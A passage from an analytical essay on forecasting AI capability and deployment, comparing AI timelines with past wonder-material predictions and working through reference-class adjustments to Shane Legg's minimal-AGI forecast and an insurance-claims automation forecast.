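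METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on how efficient the methods are. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
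2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing grows as before, the work has to increase by the square of the speedup, or between 4-fold (2²) and 9-fold (3²).
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a 12-fold gain, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, so the staff's estimate is weak support for Cotra's.

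Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less than half the credit. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't explain the speedup, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing used for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, the rate of progress is proportional to

(researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

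When AI lets researchers do twice as much work, their company has a strong reason to buy twice as much computing to test their ideas. Progress then doubles, whereas the extra work alone would have raised it by only 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46).

Even if AI deserves credit for the whole speedup because the company bought the extra computing because of AI, forecasters have reason to ask how much of the speedup came from that computing. A speedup that depends on ever more chips will slow down if chips run short. Tadepalli's argument therefore implies that physical limits matter more for capability forecasts than the ease of copying suggests.

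If AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, the effect could compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic had the bottleneck analysis removed from the published version, so outsiders can't check it.

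Penzias's 1987 extrapolation to room-temperature superconductors also rested on one exceptional year. The AI figures are better evidence because they come from many models and the mechanism is known. But a year of progress at double speed doesn't show that the speed will double again, and each further step needs better ideas, more chips or both.

The sceptics did badly here too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a large one. Most recent capability forecasts were also too slow. Confusing "possible" with "soon" is therefore not the main risk for forecasts about tasks that AI can practise and a computer can check, but it may be a serious risk for forecasts of superintelligence, where nobody has a list of the remaining steps. In deployment forecasts, the error is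 usually to assume that people will use a capability widely soon after it exists, as Hinton did with radiology.

### Incentives

People with something to gain supplied many of the early forecasts of when wonder materials would arrive, and AI companies supply much of what the public knows about AI. The bias in the materials forecasts was nearly always towards optimism, but in AI it can go either way.

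Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI doubles the speed of overall progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report the company wrote in August 2026. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97.

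METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The August wording may have been an honest judgement about a close call. But an AI company can have reason to stress fast progress to investors and slow progress to anyone who might restrict it, so a forecaster should ask who a company's estimate was meant for.

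Outside checks help, but they have limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, having an independent group see private data is better than anything in the record of nanotubes or graphene, where buyers often had only the seller's website.

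### What counts as AGI

A forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by the end of 2026 could be right, nearly right or wrong, depending on who scores it. In the autumn of 2026, three assessments of very similar models disagreed. Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI declared the arrival of AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's new model "almost" AGI. Epoch tested models on its staff's tasks and found none that could do even one to the required standard.

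Mollick at least gives a definition: "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI will fully meet the definition and still be wrong about employment.

Loose use of the word "graphene" made it easier to claim success. With AI, people have also raised the standard. They once regarded chess as the pinnacle of intelligence, but after a computer beat the world champion in 1997 they stopped treating chess programs as intelligent. Sceptics can therefore make a successful forecast look like a failure by raising the standard afterwards, just as promoters can lower it. Deployment forecasts that use words like "automate" have the same problem. Epoch's result could appear in a headline as "AI does 65% of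 the work", although the models didn't complete any task to an employee's standard.

### Surprising uses and early dismissals

A forecaster can usually guess that AI will be useful without knowing where. Hinton picked radiology and Ford picked driverless taxis, but AI for writing software became a huge market sooner. A programmer can run a faulty program and fix it, whereas a faulty driverless car can kill someone. The early buyers of new materials were also those who could tolerate faults.

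Biologists' use of general language models is a smaller surprise. The field's most famous AI tool was AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using general models, for work such as reading the literature, writing and coding, almost as often as specialised tools.

AI also gained its abilities in a surprising order. It helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably design a graphic to Epoch's standard, which few people in 2020 would have guessed. The error of expecting the wrong first use therefore also carries over to capability forecasts, where it becomes expecting the wrong first ability.

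The error of giving up too early also carries over to AI. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Anyone who took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype gave up too early, because METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives newer data suggesting that later models make programmers faster. By then the trial method had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. A failed trial of an AI model can be out of date within months, much sooner than a failed trial of a nanotube plastic, which stayed informative for years.

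### The argument over the analogy

The essay *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor* argues that nanotechnology was "the AI of the 2000s". Politicians promised it would transform everything, and the best-known picture of it, Drexler's tiny machines, turned out to be wrong. But research under the same name produced valuable things, including the particles that carry RNA in covid vaccines and the quantum dots (crystals whose colour depends on their size) in television screens.

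The essay gives three reasons why nanotechnology survived the collapse of its public image. Useful research didn't depend on the tiny machines. Companies could drop the word "nano" and sell vaccines or screens. The US government also spent about $45 billion over a quarter of a century without needing a quick return.

According to the essay, AI does worse on all three. The field's founders put the comparison with human thinking into its name. ChatGPT was both the famous demonstration and the product. Most of the money in AI is private. The essay predicts "a violent repricing event" if people stop believing in AGI, though it says the technology could still succeed.

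The argument about money is the strongest of the three. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend $45 billion on computing in under 14 months. Investors with that much at stake can't wait 25 years, so a disappointment could cut spending on chips and slow progress in capability as well as deployment.

The other two are less convincing. A company that pays for an AI model to write software doesn't need to believe in AGI, just as battery buyers don't need to believe in space elevators. The essay counts silicon chips among nanotechnology's great successes, although chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before the US programme began. With a definition that broad, nanotechnology could hardly have failed. The essay also treats Smalley's objections to atom-by-atom construction as largely correct, although the Ottawa experiments have since answered some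 of them.

The best argument against the analogy is that a test score is closer to useful work than a material's property is. A single nanotube can't hold up a bridge, however strong it is, but an AI that solves a hard mathematics problem in a test has actually solved it. A material's properties are also fixed, while AI models improve every few months. Graphene still lacks a band gap in 2026, as it did in 2004, but the faults of AI models in 2026 are a poor guide to their faults in 2028.

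The analogy is much better when an AI forecast involves physical things. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. Suppose an AI designs a room-temperature superconductor next year. Manufacturers would still have to make it in long lengths, raise the yield, find buyers and compete with copper. A forecast of when that material would reach power grids should use the track record of earlier materials almost unchanged, except where AI also speeds up the laboratory and factory work.

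In the table, "yes" means that the error carries over to AI. The last column gives the confidence in each pair of verdicts.

| Error | Capability forecasts | Deployment forecasts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the best sample for the average | Partly: when the forecast names a job and not a test | Yes: good scores with work that still needs correcting | High |
| Leaving out manufacturing | Mostly no: copies are nearly free, but research needs chips | Partly: chips, memory, packaging and electricity | Medium |
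| Assuming the incumbent stands still | No: a test doesn't change | Partly: workers use AI too, and older models are cheap | Low |
| Adding up uses without finding a buyer | No: sales pay for the next model | Mostly no: true only of some single products so far | Medium |
| Reading "possible" as "soon" | Not lately for checkable tasks; unclear for superintelligence | Yes: especially for replacing whole occupations | Medium |
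| Expecting the wrong first use | Yes: abilities arrived in a surprising order | Yes: software came before radiology and driverless fleets | Medium |
| Letting the word change meaning | Yes: "AGI", in both directions | Yes: "automate" | High |
| Relying on people who gain | Yes: but the bias can run towards caution | Yes | High for the error, low for its direction |
| Giving up too early | Yes: failed trials go out of date in months | Yes: use may rise suddenly once work is good enough | Medium |

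## How to adjust an AI forecast, with worked examples

Once you know which errors from past forecasts apply to an AI forecast, the procedure below calculates how far to adjust it. Anyone who disagrees can change one input and see how the answer changes.

1. Restate the forecast as an event with a date.
2. Decide whether it concerns capability or deployment.
3. List the steps that nobody has demonstrated yet.
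4. Choose reference classes and give each a weight.
5. Adjust the probability.
6. Record the result and what would change it.

Restating a forecast precisely can matter more than the arithmetic that follows. In October 2026 the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the LEAP panel, which defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050. Some of the 23-year gap is real disagreement, but nobody can tell how much without knowing what the report meant by AGI.

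A forecast that names a test may also need to specify the set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up that carried the model's reasoning over from one request to the next. In the organisers' standard set-up it scored 62.7%, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A forecast that AI would reach 90% by that month was therefore right or wrong depending on the set-up, which few forecasters would have thought to specify.

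The list of undemonstrated steps helps in choosing the weights. If it includes a step that nobody has done even once, the case is more like the assembler. If only production and sales remain, the case is more like superconducting tape or nanotube powder.

### Reference-class forecasting

Planners of roads and railways already choose a class of past cases and adjust their forecasts towards it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the basis of this method in 1979. People usually take an "inside view", predicting how a project will turn out from its own details, when they could take an "outside view" and ask how similar projects turned out.

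In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an example from Kahneman's experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years, a delay ratio of 3.2 against its longest estimate.

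The better a forecaster's judgement, the less the forecast should move towards the average for its reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a planner who expects a railway to cost $4 billion when similar ones cost $7 billion on average. If the planner's past guesses had a correlation of 0.6 with the actual costs, the corrected estimate would be 7 − 0.6 × (7 − 4), or $5.2 billion. If there were no correlation, the estimate should be $7 billion.

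Reference class forecasting has done fairly well in tests. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with two standard techniques on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. According to *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a review for the UK Department for Transport, the test used 56 construction projects, and the best results came from the narrowest class, earlier projects by the same company. The review also describes a study of 420 buildings in Turkey, where the method did best before the design was finished and other techniques did better afterwards.

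Other results are less favourable. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) studied Australian road projects whose planners had combined reference classes with a fixed safety margin. Their estimates compared well with those that used a fixed margin alone, but were less accurate than estimates that priced the risks of each component separately. This second comparison is rough, because the component estimates were for water projects. The consultancy that wrote the UK review also supplies reference-class data, which gives it an interest in a favourable finding.

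Evidence from political forecasting is closer to the AI case. The UK review cites a study of 399 forecasters in which those trained in probabilistic reasoning, including the use of comparison classes, were more accurate. The training took an hour or less and improved Brier scores by 6 to 12%, depending on the year, which is useful but too small to make a bad forecast good.

The UK review recommends a reference class of 20 to 30 similar projects. The wonder materials provide four overlapping cases that only loosely resemble AI. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent. These are reasons to give the materials well under half the weight in an AI forecast, though still some.

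### A capability forecast: "Minimal AGI" before 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has used a fairly stable definition of AGI for years, which makes his forecasts easier to work with than most. According to the news site Digg, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%.

In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said that a minimal AGI must be able to do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He had given nearly the same definition on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Legg requires an agent to match a Mozart or an Einstein only for "full AGI".

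Legg also proposed a two-stage test. The AI first attempts a large collection of tasks on which testers know how people typically perform, and it fails the test if it fails any one of them. If it passes, a team that is allowed to examine its inner workings spends a month or more looking for an ordinary mental task it can't do. If the team finds nothing after a few months, Legg would accept that minimal AGI had arrived.

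So the event is that an AI able to pass this test exists by 31 December 2027. This is a capability forecast, since nobody has to buy or use the system. As of December 2025, Legg thought that AI still had trouble with learning new skills over a long period, the way a new employee can, and with reasoning about pictures, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to overcoming either weakness. A forecaster should check whether the newest models still have these weaknesses, since AI can change a lot in a year.

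Most of what delayed the materials doesn't apply here, because the event requires no factory or customers. But Legg works for a company that gains from optimism, and his forecast covers everything people can typically do, which is much harder to judge from test scores than a single task. Suppose we give the materials record a weight of 25%, with a delay ratio of 2, and the unadjusted forecast the other 75%. The weight and the ratio are both judgements. A ratio of 2 is about right for the first large high-temperature superconducting magnet but understates the delay for nanotube displays and assemblers.

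To apply a delay ratio to a probability, we need an assumption about how the chance is spread over time. The simplest is a constant chance per month for as long as the event hasn't happened. If the original forecast gives probability p by the deadline and the delay ratio is r, the corrected probability is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)

For Legg's forecast:

- Chance that minimal AGI has not arrived by the deadline: 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.
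- With everything taking twice as long, the same period covers only half the original wait: 0.35^(1/2) ≈ 0.59.
- Corrected chance of arrival, if the materials are the right comparison: 1 − 0.59 = 0.41.
- Weighted answer: 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59.

The adjusted forecast is 59%, down from 65%. The table shows the answer for other choices.

| Delay ratio | Weight 10% | Weight 25% | Weight 50% | Weight 100% |
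|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the forecast is too slow) | 67% | 71% | 76% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 61% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 59% | 53% | 41% |
| 3 | 61% | 56% | 47% | 30% |
| 4 | 61% | 55% | 44% | 23% |

At a weight of 25%, the answer stays at or above 49% even if the delay ratio is infinite. People who disagree about this forecast should therefore argue mainly about whether the materials are a good comparison, and less about exactly how late they were.

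The top row is included because most recent forecasts of AI capability were too slow. Giving the remaining 75% to "no correction" ignores that record. If 25% of the weight goes to the materials at a ratio of 2, 25% to the slow AI forecasts at a ratio of 0.5, and 50% to no correction, the result is 0.25 × 41% + 0.25 × 88% + 0.5 × 65%, or about 65%. This is the same as Legg's original number because the two corrections cancel out. However, the slow forecasts came mostly from surveys and tournaments. Todd estimated a ratio of between 1 and 3 for company leaders, which is a reason to leave out the slow forecasts when adjusting Legg's.

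The result also depends on assuming a constant monthly chance. If the chance instead starts near zero and rises steadily, as it might if several problems remain, a delay ratio of 2 lowers 65% to 23% instead of 41%. Giving that 23% a weight of 25% makes the final forecast 55%.

The wording of the event can change the forecast as much as the evidence from materials does. If the AI must have finished a three-month search for failures by the deadline, it has to exist by about the end of September 2027. Under the constant-chance assumption, this earlier date lowers Legg's forecast from 65% to 56% before any correction for optimism.

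### Recording the forecast

A record should include the original forecast, the event, the classes and weights, the answer, the date, and what the forecast will become if nothing happens. If minimal AGI hasn't arrived by 1 July 2027 and there is no other news, the 59% should fall to about 33%, because more than half of the forecast period will have passed. Someone who still gives 59% then has become more optimistic, perhaps without noticing. The weight on the materials class should rise from 25% to 31%, because a slow start is more likely if AGI follows their pattern.

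Legg's forecasts show how easily this can hide a change of mind. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and thought it was about two years away. If the chance of it arriving were the same each month, nearly a year without it should have lowered his forecast to about 31% by late November 2026. He said 65% instead, which is only 15 points above his earlier forecast but more than twice what it would have been if his view hadn't changed.

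It also helps to write down in advance what would count as surprising. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing half of software tasks that take a person eight hours. By August that hadn't happened, although progress was faster than in 2024, with the length of tasks AI could do doubling about every 135 days instead of about every 185. For Legg's forecast, a suitable entry would be "raise the estimate if an AI learns an unfamiliar office job over several weeks as well as a typical new employee does".

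### A deployment forecast: insurance claims

Deployment forecasts usually depend on several things all going right, so it is often better to estimate the steps than to stretch a date. Suppose somebody predicts that by the end of 2030 a large insurer will settle most of its routine claims by AI, without a person checking each one. Five things have to happen by then:

1. The AI makes few enough mistakes on real claims.
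2. It costs less than the present process, including the cost of its mistakes.
3. Regulators allow it.
4. The insurer connects it to its old record systems.
5. The insurer keeps using it after the first embarrassing error.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each step looks likely, so a forecaster who considers them one at a time could easily expect all five to happen.

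But the steps probably aren't independent. A very reliable AI would be cheaper to run, easier to get past a regulator and less likely to embarrass anyone. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out very reliable, and each step has a 95% chance of success if it does and a 65% chance if it doesn't. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all five succeed is (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) ÷ 2, or 44%. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 80%.

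An obstacle may also have a workaround. If the regulator refuses, for example, the insurer might have one employee approve claims in large batches, provided the forecast's wording allows it.

| Assumption | Chance of the whole event |
|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 80% | 33% |
| One step has a fallback that works half the time | 37% |
| The steps are linked through the AI's reliability | 44% |
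| A separate route, such as a new insurer built around AI and then bought by the large one, has a 30% chance | 53% |
| Every step has a fallback that works half the time | 59% |

Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded avoids most of this trouble. If an AI is already accurate and cheap, the chance that regulators agree might be 90% rather than 80%. Multiplying these estimates gives the right answer however the steps are linked, but forecasters still have to add the chance of succeeding through fallbacks and separate routes.

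The method can also make almost anything look unlikely. A sceptic who splits the same plan into ten steps at 80% each gets 11%. Each part of a split step should be more likely than the whole step, so if a longer list lowers the total a lot, the forecaster has probably given each part the whole step's probability.

### How adjustments go wrong

The easiest mistake is to correct twice for the same optimism. Somebody might double Legg's timescale because materials arrived late, then double it again because AI company leaders are too optimistic, which makes the delay ratio 4 and the chance 23%. But the materials were late partly because their promoters were too optimistic, so the second correction repeats some of the first. Applying a delay ratio of 2 to the insurer's 33%, which would give 18%, makes the same mistake because the list of steps already covers most of the reasons for delay. A forecaster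 can catch this mistake by looking for two entries in the record with the same justification.

UK transport planners avoid correcting twice for the same risk by removing any safety margin from the original cost estimate before they measure how far a project overran. AI forecasters rarely state their margins, so it helps to ask whether a forecast date already includes an allowance for delay. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) argues that an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with strong evidence for the difference. If the forecaster has already made the correction, the date needs no further adjustment.

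It is harder to catch a forecaster choosing the class that gives the answer they want, because each choice can sound reasonable. A forecaster thinking of the assembler can adjust Legg's 65% to 23%, while one thinking of the mathematics of 2026 can adjust it to 88%. Forecasters deserve suspicion if they name only one class, name it after doing the calculation, or start with a fair class and then explain why this case is special. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting for special circumstances can bring back the original bias, and that such adjustments should rest on strong evidence. Writing down the classes and weights before calculating, and publishing the answer for each class, makes the choice visible.

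Leaving unfinished cases out of a reference class makes it look faster than it was. Suppose the curriculum teams that finished had completion times spread evenly between seven and ten years. Their median would be 8.5 years. But counting the 40% that gave up, only 30% of all teams would have finished by 8.5 years, and the median would be 9.5. If every case in a class has a completion date, the unfinished ones may have been left out.

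Finally, people often move a date and forget to widen the range around it. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes the method as both shifting the best guess towards the class average and expanding the range to that of the class. In the UK review's data, the median computer project finished on time, so somebody who looked only at the median would make no correction, even though one in five projects took at least 58% longer than planned.

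Suppose a company expects a product in two to four years. Adding two years gives a range of four to six years, which is just as precise, and nothing in the record justifies that precision. Doubling the forecast gives four to eight years. If the actual wait could be anywhere from one to four times the forecast, the range is two to 16 years.

### Why a later date may not mean later preparation

An adjusted forecast usually gives a slightly later date than the original. Postponing preparations by the same amount can be a mistake when being caught unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon.

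Suppose a government office needs six months to prepare for minimal AGI. It can start now, or wait six months and save $1 million. If minimal AGI arrives before the office is ready, the damage is $20 million. Waiting adds to the expected damage only because minimal AGI might arrive between six and 12 months from now. Before then the office is unready either way, and after that it is ready either way. The table uses Legg's forecast with a constant monthly chance of arrival.

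| Forecast | Median date | Chance of arrival in months 6 to 12 | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's 65%, unadjusted | August 2027 | 24% | $4.7 million |
| Adjusted to 59% | October 2027 | 22% | $4.4 million |
| Delay ratio 2, full weight | May 2028 | 17% | $3.3 million |
| Delay ratio 4, full weight | October 2029 | 10% | $2.0 million |

The median moves by more than two years between the first row and the last, but in every row the office should start now, because waiting saves only $1 million. The decision depends on the chance of an early arrival, and the median is a poor guide to that. But if the monthly chance starts near zero and rises steadily, the chance of arrival in those six months is only about 4% at a delay ratio of 4. Waiting would then cost about $0.8 million on average, less than the $1 million it saves, so the office would do slightly better to wait. Preparations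 can also go out of date, which is another reason to delay the parts that depend on details of the technology.

Transport planners already choose how much risk to accept instead of planning for the median. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* reports that under the UK's 2004 guidance, a road planner who could accept a 50% risk of going over budget added 15% to the estimated cost, while one who could accept only a 20% risk added 32%.

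A business that loses money when a technology is late should instead pay most attention to the chance of delay. For a company thinking of building a claims centre around AI, that is the 67% chance that the insurer won't be using it by 2030. Bayer should have done the same with nanotubes. The company can still build in phases, as Cnano is doing with its nanotube plant.
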